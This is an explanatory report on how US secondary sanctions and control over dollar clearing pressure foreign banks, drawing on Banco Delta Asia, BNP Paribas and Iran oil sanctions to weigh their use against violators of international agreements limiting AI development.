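# Secondary Sanctions and Dollar Leverage Against Violators of AI Agreements

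## How dollar payments give the United States leverage over foreign banks

Secondary sanctions are penalties that a government puts on foreign banks, firms or individuals for doing business with a country or company it has sanctioned, even when that business happens wholly outside the sanctioning country. The United States uses them far more than any other country. It can do so because banks worldwide need to make and receive payments in dollars, and most large dollar payments between countries pass through accounts at banks in the United States. A foreign bank that loses those accounts loses much of its international business. American officials have used that threat against banks dealing with Iran, North Korea and Russia.

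The same threat might one day help enforce an AI agreement, meaning an international agreement that limits or monitors AI development, for example by capping the computing power a developer may use to train a model. A violator could be a state or company that does what the agreement forbids, say by training a model above the cap in an undeclared data center, or a state that never joined but whose conduct the members have resolved to stop. No agreement capping AI development is in force, though drafts exist and some list sanctions among the responses to a violation. No government has yet used dollar sanctions for this purpose, so the evidence on how they would work has to come from their other uses.

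### A dollar payment from Turkey to Malaysia

Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Malaysian supplier $1 million for electronic components. Neither firm is American, and the goods never pass through the United States. The importer is willing to pay in lira, but the supplier has little use for it, and both firms are used to pricing in dollars.

The importer's bank in Istanbul and the supplier's bank in Kuala Lumpur hold no accounts with each other. What each of them does have is a dollar account at a bank in New York. A bank that holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments for it is a correspondent bank, and the payment runs through two of them:

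1. The importer tells its Istanbul bank to pay. The bank takes $1 million from the importer's dollar balance, or sells it the dollars for lira.
2. The Istanbul bank instructs its New York correspondent to debit its account and pay the Malaysian bank's correspondent, for the benefit of the supplier.
3. The first New York bank checks the names in the instruction against the lists kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. If nothing matches, it debits the Istanbul bank's account and pays the second New York bank.
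4. The second New York bank runs its own check, credits the Malaysian bank's account and notifies it.
5. The Malaysian bank credits the supplier.

The whole transaction consists of changes to ledgers, so no dollars have left the United States. The ledgers that matter for the two foreign banks are in New York.

In the third step, one New York bank pays another, mainly through one of two systems, Fedwire or CHIPS. Fedwire, run by the Federal Reserve, moves money between the two banks' accounts at the central bank one payment at a time, and each payment is final immediately. CHIPS, a private system owned by large banks, offsets payments against each other, so a bank that sends and receives billions of dollars a day needs much less cash to do so. International payments rely heavily on CHIPS. FF News reported in April 2024 that about 95% of CHIPS payments are the dollar leg of a transfer that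 begins or ends in another country. According to The Clearing House, which operates CHIPS, the system handled an average of $2.01 trillion a day in 2025, in about 632,000 payments, and $2.21 trillion a day over the first 83 business days of 2026. It had 42 participants, and thousands of other banks around the world can reach it only through one of them.

Some dollar payments skip the third step. If the Turkish and Malaysian banks use the same correspondent, it debits one account and credits the other on its own books. A large foreign bank may use its own New York branch as a correspondent, but American regulators supervise that branch. Hong Kong also has a local system for clearing dollars, but the commercial bank that settles its payments needs dollar balances in the United States, so those payments still depend indirectly on New York.

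### Messages and settlement

The instruction in the second step and the notice in the fourth usually travel over SWIFT, which carries messages but does not move money. SWIFT is one of the main cases in *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973 to replace telegrams and telex, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that the future Citibank was building. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016, Farrell and Newman report, SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

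Different governments control SWIFT and dollar settlement. SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian and European law. It disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012 because the European Union had forbidden it to serve them, and Farrell and Newman doubt that Washington could easily have forced the step against united European opposition. European law does not fully protect SWIFT from American pressure, however, and in 2018 it dropped Iranian banks again under American threat, over the EU's objections. Washington needs no European cooperation to cut a bank off from dollar settlement. A bank without a correspondent account can still send payment instructions over SWIFT, but nobody will carry them out. Losing only the SWIFT connection is less serious, because the bank could still get instructions to New York through some other channel, though slowly and awkwardly.

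### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions are prohibitions that bind persons and transactions under the sanctioning state's own jurisdiction. US primary sanctions cover citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law, and anyone physically in the country. They therefore cover the two New York banks in the example. If the Malaysian supplier were on OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list), whose members' US assets are frozen, the first New York bank to notice would have to hold the $1 million in a frozen account and report it, leaving the importer without the money and the supplier unpaid.

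American authorities also treat the foreign parties as violators. It is an offense to *cause* a violation of US sanctions, and a foreign firm that sends a forbidden payment through New York causes an American bank to provide a prohibited service. This applies even when the payment's route is the only American element in the case. Godfrey Phillips India, a tobacco company, shipped tobacco from India to North Korea, and its customer paid in dollars through intermediaries outside the United States. The payments passed through American correspondent accounts, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay OFAC $332,500. Much larger cases have also been based on payments through New York, including the one in which the French bank BNP Paribas paid nearly $9 billion in 2014.

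Lawyers disagree about whether this is a primary or a secondary sanction. The US government considers it primary because the payment passes through American territory. Critics respond that a few seconds on a New York ledger is a weak basis for regulating trade between India and North Korea, and that such cases are secondary sanctions in substance. OFAC has relied on the theory less recently, though it has not renounced it. All fifteen enforcement actions it announced between January 2025 and mid-May 2026 had some firmer link to the United States.

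Secondary sanctions in the strict sense target transactions with no American link. If the Turkish importer pays the listed supplier in euros through a bank in Frankfurt, no dollar moves and no American bank sees the payment, so OFAC has no violation to fine. But OFAC can threaten to cut off the Malaysian bank that received the euros from the American banks it uses for everything else. If OFAC carries out the threat, its order binds the American banks. The Malaysian bank has broken no American law and can ignore Washington if it is willing to lose its dollar accounts. The United States can therefore influence conduct it has no ordinary power to regulate, but its influence over a given bank depends heavily on how much that bank wants those accounts.

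### Three ways to cut off a bank

The most severe penalty is to put the bank itself on the SDN list. Its property in the United States, including money in its correspondent accounts, is then "blocked", meaning nobody may pay it out, transfer it or otherwise deal in it. US persons may not deal with the bank without a license. In practice the effect spreads beyond US persons, because a European or Asian bank that keeps serving a listed bank may be listed too.

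OFAC can also restrict a foreign bank's correspondent accounts without freezing its assets. It may forbid American banks to open or keep such accounts, or it may allow the accounts under strict conditions, such as a ban on trade finance or a cap on the size of payments. The milder option lets the United States put pressure on a bank that it does not want to collapse.

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the Treasury, through its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, find that a foreign bank is "of primary money laundering concern" and then impose measures ranging from extra record-keeping to a ban on correspondent accounts. The full ban requires a regulation, which normally means a published proposal and time for comment. These measures do not freeze the bank's assets. Section 311's weakness against violators of an AI agreement is that the finding must concern money laundering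 or related financial crime. A bank that openly lent money for a forbidden data center would probably not qualify on that ground alone, though one that disguised the payments might.

The other two penalties rest mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Congress has also passed statutes, notably on Iran and North Korea, that give OFAC separate authority to restrict accounts under those programs. No such statute exists for an AI agreement, so unless Congress passed one, a president who wanted to act against a violator's banks would start from IEEPA.

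Under the act, the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, then issues an executive order describing whose property it blocks. The Treasury decides who fits the description, and OFAC publishes the names. The federal appeals court in Washington went through each step in *Diegelmann v. Bessent*, decided in July 2026. President Biden had declared an emergency over Russian conduct in 2021, with an order covering anyone operating in sectors of the Russian economy chosen by the Treasury. OFAC added metals and mining in 2023. In 2024 it blocked the property of Axel and Fritz Diegelmann, a German father and son who traded in precious metals, and of three companies that Axel owned. They had bought Russian gold and argued that buying gold bars is not operating in Russia's mining sector, but the court ruled against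 them.

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *DC Circuit Endorses Broad Reach of US Sanctions Targeting the Russian Metals* (2026), reads the decision as a warning to buyers, brokers and intermediaries outside Russia. The warning is fair, but the ruling is narrower than it looks. The judges held that "procuring" materials covers buying them, but they declined to decide whether a refined gold bar is a "geological material" because the Diegelmanns had not raised the point in the lower court. A commentary titled *OFAC Diegelmann* adds that OFAC had accused the traders of disguising where the metal came from, so this was not an ordinary secondary sanctions case. The decision clearly shows how hard an OFAC listing is to fight. The court described its review as "extremely deferential" on national security matters, and it found the link to Russia in a classified record.

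### What the tariff ruling left of the emergency powers act

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from nearly every trading partner, which no president had done before. Importers sued, and for a few months there was some doubt about whether the act would survive in its familiar form. Before the ruling, the sanctions lawyers Smith and Toussaint (2026) pointed out in *Tariffs and sanctions* that the act underpins nearly all of OFAC's programs and that many of the arguments against the tariffs could also apply to sanctions. Some sanctions emergencies have run for decades. Sanctions on an economy as large as Russia's or China's might also count as a matter of vast "economic and political significance", for which the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress.

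In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on February 20, six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The act lets a president "regulate" importation, but a tariff is a tax, and the majority could find no statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The majority's reasoning favors OFAC. IEEPA contains nine verbs, including "block", "prohibit" and "nullify", and the majority reasoned that each describes something a president might do in "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Their examples included a 1995 order that prohibited transactions with people threatening the Middle East peace process. Freezing a bank's property and forbidding Americans to deal with it is the ordinary use of the act, and the Court found tariffs unusual by comparison.

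The justices split on the major questions doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues would have applied it, three others in the majority thought it unnecessary, and the three dissenters would not have applied it to foreign affairs statutes. That part of the Roberts opinion is therefore not binding, and it also relied on the fact that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose tariffs in peacetime. Someone challenging a very large new sanctions program could still try the argument, perhaps with three votes to start from, but they would be asking the Court to doubt a power it had just described as normal.

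The ruling did remove one way of putting pressure on third parties. In 2025 the president used IEEPA to raise tariffs on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. Such a tariff punishes a whole country for trading with a target, much as secondary sanctions punish a bank, and presidents can no longer use IEEPA to impose one. They can still impose tariffs under other statutes, but these either limit the rate and duration or require an investigation first.

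A president could probably declare an emergency under IEEPA over AI development abroad. No challenge to a president's declaration of an IEEPA emergency has ever succeeded, according to Smith and Toussaint, and an existing emergency concerning AI already supports the Treasury's limits on American investment in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies. Congress can end an emergency only by a joint resolution, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, and the president can veto that resolution. Current law therefore seems to pose little obstacle to sanctioning a violator's banks, and the harder question is whether those banks would give way.

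### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman use a theory of networks to explain why so much of the world's payment traffic runs through one country. They argue that important networks become more lopsided over time because a newcomer gains most by connecting to the member that already has the most connections. A small Malaysian bank, for example, will want to keep its dollars at a bank that can pay everyone else, and by opening an account there it makes that bank slightly more useful to the next arrival. Eventually a few hubs have most of the links. Members lose out by leaving unless everyone else leaves too, so the pattern lasts even when many of them dislike it. Economists and political scientists had mostly treated interdependence as mutual, meaning that two countries that rely on each other can each hurt the other but neither gains much by trying. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye,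 the best-known writers in this tradition, expected lopsided networks to even out with time.

Banks built hubs because hubs are cheap and efficient, and nobody needs to have planned them as an instrument of power. But a state that can give orders to a hub gains what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

The panopticon effect is the ability to see what passes through the hub. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, and SWIFT could not easily refuse because it kept a mirror data center in Virginia. American investigators could then trace payments between people who had no dealings with the United States. Correspondent banks can provide similar information. In the Turkish example, the Treasury can ask the two New York banks who paid whom and how much. The chokepoint effect is the ability to deny others the use of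 the hub or penalize them for how they use it, as secondary sanctions on banks do.

To use either, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions suited to the job. The EU had jurisdiction over SWIFT, but it had no equivalent of OFAC and could act only when its member states agreed. In Farrell and Newman's account, it turned SWIFT against Iran only after American prodding. On the internet, the United States could collect enormous amounts of data from cables and technology companies on its soil, but it lacked the legal means to make those companies cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better. In dollar clearing, the United States meets both conditions without needing an ally's agreement, because the accounts are in New York and OFAC administers the sanctions.

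The theory has limits, some of which Farrell and Newman acknowledge. They tested it on SWIFT and the internet, in what they call a plausibility probe, and mentioned dollar clearing only as another place where the same pattern seemed to hold. The theory does not apply to every market. Oil, for example, has many sellers and routes, so it cannot be blocked at a single point, although payment for it may be. A country with little foreign trade also has little to lose from being cut off. Farrell and Newman expect that when a state uses a hub as a weapon, other states will be more likely to build alternatives, as China has done with its cross-border payment system, CIPS. They were most concerned that European allies might defect, because those states could more credibly build their own hub.

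### The bank's decision

The theory explains why the United States can make the threat. Whether a bank gives in depends on its own position, and a simple formula captures most of it. Let *p* be the chance, as the bank sees it, that Washington will punish it for continuing to serve the target. Let *D* be the value of the dollar business it would lose, and *T* its profit from the target, both measured over the same number of years. The bank should drop the target when

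*p* × *D* > *T*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *T* / *D*.

Suppose a bank's dollar business is worth $2 billion and it makes $20 million from the target. The bank breaks even when the chance of punishment is 1%, which is $20 million divided by $2 billion. If it puts the chance at 0.5%, its expected loss is $10 million and it does better to keep the customer. At 2%, the expected loss is $40 million and it does better to drop the customer. Since a threat that will almost certainly never be carried out is enough to change the bank's decision, a warning letter or a visit from a Treasury official can have the same effect as a sanction. A cautious bank will drop the customer at an even lower probability, because the formula leaves out the risk that losing dollar access could set off a run that destroys the rest of its business.

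The same arithmetic explains overcompliance, in which banks refuse even lawful business with a sanctioned country. If a customer brings in only $200,000, this bank's threshold falls to 0.01 percent. Paying lawyers to confirm that the business is legal may also cost more than the customer is worth.

A bank with the same $20 million from the target but only $10 million of dollar business has a threshold of 200%, which no probability can reach. Even if punishment were certain, the bank would lose $10 million and keep $20 million, so the threat gives it no reason to comply.

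Washington can raise *p* by issuing warnings and punishing some banks as examples, but it has much less control over *D*, which depends on how the bank makes its money. A very large bank has an enormous *D* but may still be hard to pressure, because cutting it off would also hurt American banks and companies. If its managers think Washington would back down, their estimate of *p* may be close to zero. A government that wants its banks to resist can penalize those that comply, which in effect adds to the right-hand side of the formula. The target can also pay the bank above-market prices, which raises *T*, or move its business to a bank with almost no dollar business to lose. If no such bank exists, a friendly government can set one up.

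## Why foreign banks comply, from Banco Delta Asia to BNP Paribas

A bank deciding whether to keep a customer under US sanctions has to estimate how likely punishment is and how severe it would be. Between 2005 and 2014, American authorities gave foreign bankers good reason to raise both estimates. The two best-known cases involved Banco Delta Asia, a small family bank in Macau with some North Korean customers, and BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France.

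### The run on Banco Delta Asia

Stanley Au's father and great-uncle founded Banco Delta Asia in 1935. In *Petition of Mr. Stanley Au and Delta Asia Group (Holdings) Ltd* (2007), Au described it as an ordinary retail bank with over 40,000 accounts in a territory of about 500,000 people. He estimated that North Korean business brought in about 7% of its revenue.

On September 15, 2005, the Treasury named Banco Delta Asia under Section 311, which lets it act against foreign banks it considers a money-laundering concern. The Treasury alleged in *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2005) that the bank had served North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years, and that senior managers had accepted counterfeit dollars from North Korean officials and agreed to put them into circulation.

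The announcement had almost no immediate legal effect, because the Treasury had only proposed a rule forbidding American banks to hold accounts for Banco Delta Asia, and it took another 18 months to adopt one. But depositors reacted within a day, withdrawing more than 40 million patacas (about $5 million) that Friday, according to Radio Free Asia's *Macau Calls For Calm in Wake of U.S. Money-Laundering Charge* (2005). The Macau government appealed for calm and insisted that the bank was financially sound, but it soon had to take over the bank's management. It also froze about $25 million in 52 accounts linked to North Korea.

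Banks elsewhere then began to drop North Korea, although nobody had ordered them to. In December 2005 the Treasury warned American banks that North Korean customers might seek new accounts, and it encouraged banks worldwide to take similar precautions. Stuart Levey, the under secretary for financial intelligence, visited several countries to make the same point. By April 2006 at least two dozen institutions had restricted or ended their North Korean business, according to *In the News* (2007), a chronology by the National Committee on North Korea. Levey's colleague Daniel Glaser said in his *Testimony* to the Senate (2006) that some of them were in China, Japan, Vietnam, Mongolia and Singapore. He took the number from press reports, so it is approximate. Many firms and banks refused even legal business, as the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear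 Deal* noted at the time. North Korea is poor and trades little, so few banks earned enough from it to risk a run like the one in Macau.

The evidence against Banco Delta Asia remained in dispute. When the Treasury adopted its rule in March 2007, it said in *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia* (2007) that its investigation had confirmed the bank's willingness to overlook crime. Au replied that the auditors Ernst & Young had found no money laundering, and that since 1994 the bank had sent its wholesale dollar deposits to another bank to be checked for counterfeits. He also claimed that he had offered in 1994 to stop taking North Korean cash, but that American agents had asked him to continue because he was helping their investigation. Au had an obvious interest in saying this. But the other banks had cut their ties on the Treasury's accusation alone, long before anyone could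 weigh the two accounts.

### Why the money was hard to return

North Korea responded by boycotting the six-party talks on its nuclear program and demanding its money back. In October 2006, with the accounts still frozen, it tested its first nuclear device. The measure had changed banks' behavior within months, but it had not stopped North Korea from building weapons.

In February 2007 North Korea agreed to first steps toward shutting down its nuclear facilities, on the understanding that Washington would settle the dispute over the accounts. The Treasury closed its investigation in March, which left Macau free to release the money, but no bank would accept it. American officials suggested that North Korea withdraw the money in cash, but it insisted on a bank transfer, which most analysts read as an attempt to get back into the international financial system. The State Department asked the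 American bank Wachovia to help, without success. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, promised not to "allow $26 million or $25 million get between us and a deal", as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Behind the Blacklisting of Banco Delta Asia* (2007).

The money, about $23 million, finally moved in June. It went from Macau's monetary authority to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, then to Russia's central bank, and then to a commercial bank in the Russian Far East where North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank had an account. The United States gave the Russians written guarantees, which appear in a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Moscow, *Transmittal of USG Assurances Regarding Banco Delta Asia* (2007). It promised to take no legal action against any Russian party over the transfer and to cover their expenses if anyone else challenged it. The two governments made these promises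 binding under international law.

Washington had driven banks away from North Korea with an announcement, but it couldn't bring them back the same way. A bank loses only a small fee if it refuses a legitimate payment and may lose its dollar accounts if it accepts the wrong one, so bankers have little reason to believe the first official who says the danger has passed. The Treasury itself kept its rule against Banco Delta Asia until August 2020, when it settled a lawsuit with the bank, according to NK News' *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering*. Some Section 311 cases end sooner. The Treasury withdrew its finding against Multibanka, a Latvian bank, after 15 months of reforms.

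This could be a serious problem for an AI agreement. Its members would want to offer a violator sanctions relief in exchange for, say, shutting down an undeclared data center. A violator that knew the North Korean case might doubt that banks would come back, and so see less reason to comply.

### How BNP Paribas disguised its payments

BNP Paribas had far more dollar business to lose than Banco Delta Asia, yet it served sanctioned countries for years. In 1997, shortly after the United States imposed sanctions on Sudan, the bank's Geneva subsidiary became the only European correspondent for a state-owned Sudanese bank. By 2006 the subsidiary managed letters of credit (a bank's promises to pay sellers once goods have shipped) for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. More than 90% of these letters were in dollars. BNP Paribas admitted this in the U.S. Department of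 Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2014).

BNP Paribas left its Sudanese clients' names out of payment messages to get these dollars past the name-checking filters at New York banks. Until 2004 it instructed staff, in a written policy, never to mention Sudanese entities in messages to American banks. It also used cover payments, which split a transfer into two messages. One goes directly to the recipient's bank with full details, and the other, which names only the banks, goes to New York to move the money.

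For many Sudanese payments it added a further layer, using banks outside Sudan that its staff called "satellite banks". An outgoing payment took two steps:

1. The Sudanese bank moved dollars from its account at BNP Paribas in Geneva to the satellite bank's account there. Both accounts were on the same books, so nothing passed through New York.
2. The satellite bank sent the same amount through an American bank to whomever the Sudanese bank wanted to pay. The American bank saw only an ordinary payment from a bank with no apparent link to Sudan.

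Staff in Geneva often had the satellite bank wait a day or two between the steps so that American investigators couldn't match them. In August 2005 a senior compliance officer there counted nine Arab banks that used their accounts only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks, and warned that this amounted to circumventing the embargo. Compliance officers raised their concerns with executives at a meeting the next month. A senior executive from Paris dismissed the concerns and asked that nobody take minutes.

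The bank's internal emails show unusually clearly how it judged the risk. In October 2004 a law firm advised that American authorities might be unable to penalize BNP Paribas if it cleared the payments through an American bank it did not own. BNP Paribas therefore moved most of its Sudanese business to such a bank. In December 2005 regulators fined the Dutch bank ABN AMRO $80 million for handling similar payments. A month later a BNP Paribas compliance officer told colleagues that "a risk which we thought was non-existent is becoming a little less so".

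Legal warnings alone did not change BNP Paribas's behavior. By the summer of 2006, its lawyers had warned of possible criminal liability, and its new policy acknowledged that US sanctions applied to dollar payments by foreign banks. Yet that July a committee of senior managers let the Sudanese business continue because the commercial stakes were "significant". The bank moved another $6.4 billion for Sudanese clients over the next year and stopped only after OFAC officials raised the matter in person. Its dollar business with Cuba lasted until 2010. Some payments for an Iranian-controlled company continued until November 2012, long after the bank had promised to cooperate with prosecutors.

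### The $8.97 billion penalty

BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in July 2014. It was the first global bank to agree to plead guilty to large-scale violations of US sanctions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* (2014). The penalty was $8.9736 billion, consisting of a $140 million fine and the forfeiture of $8.8336 billion. The forfeiture equaled the full value of the illegal payments the bank had admitted to, whereas a bank's profit on a payment is usually only a small fraction of its value. OFAC's share was $963 million, which the bank satisfied through its payment to the Justice Department. Thirteen employees also had to leave, including the group's chief operating officer.

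New York's banking regulator also temporarily banned BNP Paribas from some dollar clearing. For a year from January 2015, the business lines most involved in the misconduct could not clear dollars through the bank's New York branch. For two years, the bank also could not clear dollars in New York or London for banks outside its group, as Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches* reported. The bans hurt the bank, but most of it kept its access to dollars.

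BNP Paribas broke American law, at least as American authorities interpret it, by sending forbidden payments through New York. Its punishment, though large, was therefore not a secondary sanction. Prosecutors were punishing past conduct, and they had to establish what the bank had done. Banco Delta Asia's case was closer to a secondary sanction, although US officials called it a protective measure. The Treasury used American control over dollar accounts to punish a bank in Macau for its dealings with North Korea, and it did not have to prove a crime in court.

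A bank that wants to keep its customer cannot rule out a secondary sanction by switching currencies. Switching would have helped BNP Paribas, where compliance staff urged their colleagues for years to convert the Cuban loans into euros, because it would have kept the payments out of New York and so outside the law the bank was breaking. Secondary sanctions were still a risk for foreign banks that stopped handling dollars for Iran's Bank Saderat, which then had to do its foreign exchange business in euros. In *Isolating Proliferators and Sponsors of Terror* (2007), Glaser and OFAC's director, Adam Szubin, warned Congress that giving up the dollars had reduced these banks' risk but not removed it.

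Together, the two kinds of punishment threatened both small and large banks. Banco Delta Asia had shown that an accusation could bring down a small bank's management, but the managers of a very large bank might reasonably have thought that Washington would not treat them the same way. The BNP Paribas case showed that a bank too important to cut off could still face a very large fine, about 112 times what ABN AMRO had paid. BNP Paribas was also the seventh large international bank to settle a sanctions case with the Manhattan district attorney since 2009. The seven cases produced about $12 billion in forfeitures, and any bank that had been hiding payments could see that investigators were working through its competitors.

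### Banks that act before any order

Treasury officials had noticed by 2007 that foreign banks often applied US sanctions without any legal duty. Glaser and Szubin called this a "force multiplier" and gave two reasons: most bankers did not want to help terrorists or weapons programs, and keeping a few suspect customers was not worth the risk to a bank's reputation or its American business.

BNP Paribas is good evidence that the second reason mattered more. In September 2006 Glaser told senators that UBS had cut off all dealings with Iran and that HSBC and Credit Suisse had reduced theirs. BNP Paribas was then partway through moving $6.4 billion for Sudan. One of its managers in Geneva had described Darfur as a "humanitarian catastrophe" two years earlier, and compliance officers in Paris had warned about the bank's role in Sudan, but the business continued until OFAC intervened.

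The fines gave compliance departments much more influence. Foreign banks now screen customers and payments themselves, much as the filters in New York do, and they often refuse a customer before any authority asks. BNP Paribas encountered this in December 2011, when a British bank blocked a payment involving BNP's Iranian-controlled client and refused to deal with that client again. In 2020 the United States sanctioned Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's chief executive, who complained that she had to keep piles of cash at home because no bank would serve her. Peter Harrell, in the Brookings brief *Has the US Reached "Peak Sanctions"?* (2024), points out that even Chinese banks must therefore have turned her away, although she governed a Chinese city with Beijing's support.

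Harrell cites LexisNexis estimates that companies spent $65 billion in a year on financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada, and $45 billion in the Asia-Pacific region. LexisNexis sells compliance technology, and its figures include work against money laundering, so they overstate the cost of complying with sanctions alone.

### Fines and secondary designations since 2009

Ivan Timofeev's *U.S. Enforcement of Economic Sanctions* (2025) gives the fullest recent counts of sanctions fines. Timofeev heads the Russian International Affairs Council in Moscow and is critical of the sanctions, but he worked largely from American government documents. He found 293 Treasury fines between 2009 and May 2025, worth about $7.3 billion. Most were imposed on American companies, but the 71 foreign firms not owned by Americans paid 95.7% of the money. Ten cases made up $5.75 billion of the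 total, and nine of those involved large European banks. These sums exclude what banks paid to prosecutors and other regulators, so BNP Paribas accounts for less than $1 billion of the total.

Many of the largest fines resulted from payments through New York. OFAC announced 127 enforcement actions between January 2017 and January 2025. About a fifth relied at least partly on the use of dollars as the link to the United States, and those cases produced 60% of the penalties.

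Fines come more than six years after the violation on average, and Timofeev counted only 23 for breaches of the Russia sanctions from 2017 through May 2025. Secondary designations can come much sooner. He counted 976 companies that the United States sanctioned for helping Russia between February 2022 and January 2025: 97 in 2022, 264 in 2023, 475 in 2024 and 140 in January 2025. His definition is broad, covering firms accused of evading sanctions as well as those that simply dealt with a listed Russian company. China had the most, with 283, followed by the United Arab Emirates with 125 and Turkey with 118.

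Only 23 of the 976 designations were for financial services, and none of the companies was a large multinational. Timofeev takes this as a sign that the threat deters big firms, which is plausible given how much they have to lose. But Washington also has reason to spare companies whose collapse would hurt their American partners, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

Small firms are much harder to deter, because when the United States lists one, its owners can register another. About 60% of the designated companies had no website, which suggests to Timofeev that they were set up just to get around the sanctions. One Indian company, KDG Engineering, made more than 1,500 deliveries to Russia of goods with both civilian and military uses.

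## Sanctions on Iran's oil and banks with allied support, 2010–2015

Foreign banks lost little business by dropping North Korea because it traded so little, but Iran was a much more valuable customer. In 2011 it exported about 2.6 million barrels of oil a day, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Under sanctions, Iran's crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015). China bought 550,000 barrels a day, India 320,000, Japan 315,000 and South Korea 250,000, and the European Union bought nearly 600,000. Washington wanted to reduce Iran's oil income to pressure it over its nuclear program. It could not easily shut the banks of all these countries out of the dollar system, so it needed a threat that their governments could accept.

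### The 2010 act on foreign banks' accounts

President Obama signed the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA) on July 1, 2010, weeks after the UN Security Council adopted its fourth set of sanctions on Iran. The act let the Treasury close or restrict a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in the United States if the bank knowingly did significant business with certain Iranian customers. These included the Revolutionary Guard Corps (a military force with large business interests) and Iranian banks that the United States had blacklisted over weapons programs or terrorism.

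The U.S. Treasury explained the terms to bankers in *CISADA*, a set of questions and answers. A bank acted "knowingly" if it knew what it was doing or should have known. Whether a transaction was "significant" depended on its size and frequency, managers' awareness of it, any deception involved, and whatever else the Treasury considered relevant. The Treasury stated no amount below which a payment was safe, so a cautious bank had reason to refuse every payment. The Treasury also said it would generally contact a bank before making a finding, which gave the bank a chance to close its Iranian accounts quietly.

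CISADA did not generally stop foreign banks from dealing with Iran's central bank, which received much of the oil money. In November 2011 the Treasury found that the central bank had moved billions of dollars to blacklisted Iranian banks that year, and had tried to evade sanctions by minimizing the direct involvement of large international banks.

### Section 1245 and the exception for oil buyers

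Congress responded with section 1245 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2012, which Obama signed on December 31, 2011. Foreign banks that knowingly handled significant transactions with Iran's central bank now risked losing their American accounts. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Amends Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations* set out the timetable. Privately owned banks risked sanctions for most non-oil business with the central bank from February 29, 2012, and for oil payments from June 28. State-owned banks, including foreign central banks, risked them only for oil transactions, also from June 28. Sales of food and medicine were exempt.

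The United States could sanction banks that paid for Iranian oil only if the president found that other countries could supply enough oil for buyers to cut their purchases from Iran significantly. Obama made this finding in March 2012, citing spare capacity and increased production elsewhere, and repeated it in June.

Under the second condition, a country's banks were exempt for 180 days if the secretary of state found that the country had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian crude. The U.S. statute, *Imposition of Sanctions with Respect to the Financial Sector of Iran*, sets no percentage. As amended, it counts cuts in price or volume as significant reductions if they move "toward a complete cessation" of purchases. To renew the exemption, a country had to make further significant cuts, or stay at zero once it had stopped buying.

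Congress made a bank's safety from sanctions depend on how much Iranian oil its whole country bought, which gave governments a reason to press their refiners to buy less. The South Korean government, for example, had far more control over refiners' purchases than a bank in Seoul did. A government could also protect all its country's banks by cutting purchases gradually.

Japan and ten EU countries received exceptions to the US sanctions on Iranian oil on March 20, 2012 (FDD, *China, Singapore Exempted From US Iran Oil Sanctions*, 2012). India, South Korea, Turkey and four others followed on June 11. China and Singapore received theirs on June 28, the day the sanctions took effect, which brought the total to 20 economies. In December, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton renewed the exceptions for China, India, South Korea, Turkey and five others because they had made "additional reductions"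 (Clinton, *Statement by Secretary of State Hillary Clinton on Iranian Oil Purchases*, 2012).

In the White House's *Background Press Briefing Via Teleconference on Iran Sanctions* (2012), officials gave another reason for going slowly. If too much Iranian oil left the market at once, the price would rise and Iran would earn more on each barrel it still sold, so at double the price it could sell half as much without losing revenue.

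The vague standard also let the United States avoid a confrontation with China. China had bought 25% less Iranian crude between January and May 2012 than in the same months of 2011, but it had also been arguing with Iran over prices. When a reporter asked whether the price dispute explained the drop, one official declined to speculate. Another said China had acted for its own commercial and energy reasons. The United States could therefore count the reduction as compliance even if sanctions had contributed little to it.

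In August 2015, while defending the nuclear deal, Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew wrote that cutting off countries such as China, Japan, India and South Korea would cause "financial hemorrhaging" in the United States too, as quoted in Tasnim News Agency's *Jacob Lew* (2015). Bankers in those countries could presumably see this as well. Because of the exception, Washington never had to find out whether they would have believed a threat to cut off all of those countries.

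### Europe's embargo and SWIFT

The EU stopped buying Iranian oil altogether when its embargo took full effect on July 1, 2012. It also banned European companies from reinsuring Iranian oil. The U.S. Energy Information Administration reported that European insurers understood the ban to mean they could not cover any refinery processing Iranian crude. Refiners in India and South Korea relied heavily on European insurance, so they had to look for other insurers or other oil. The insurance ban therefore gave Europe some leverage over Asian buyers that did not depend on the dollar.

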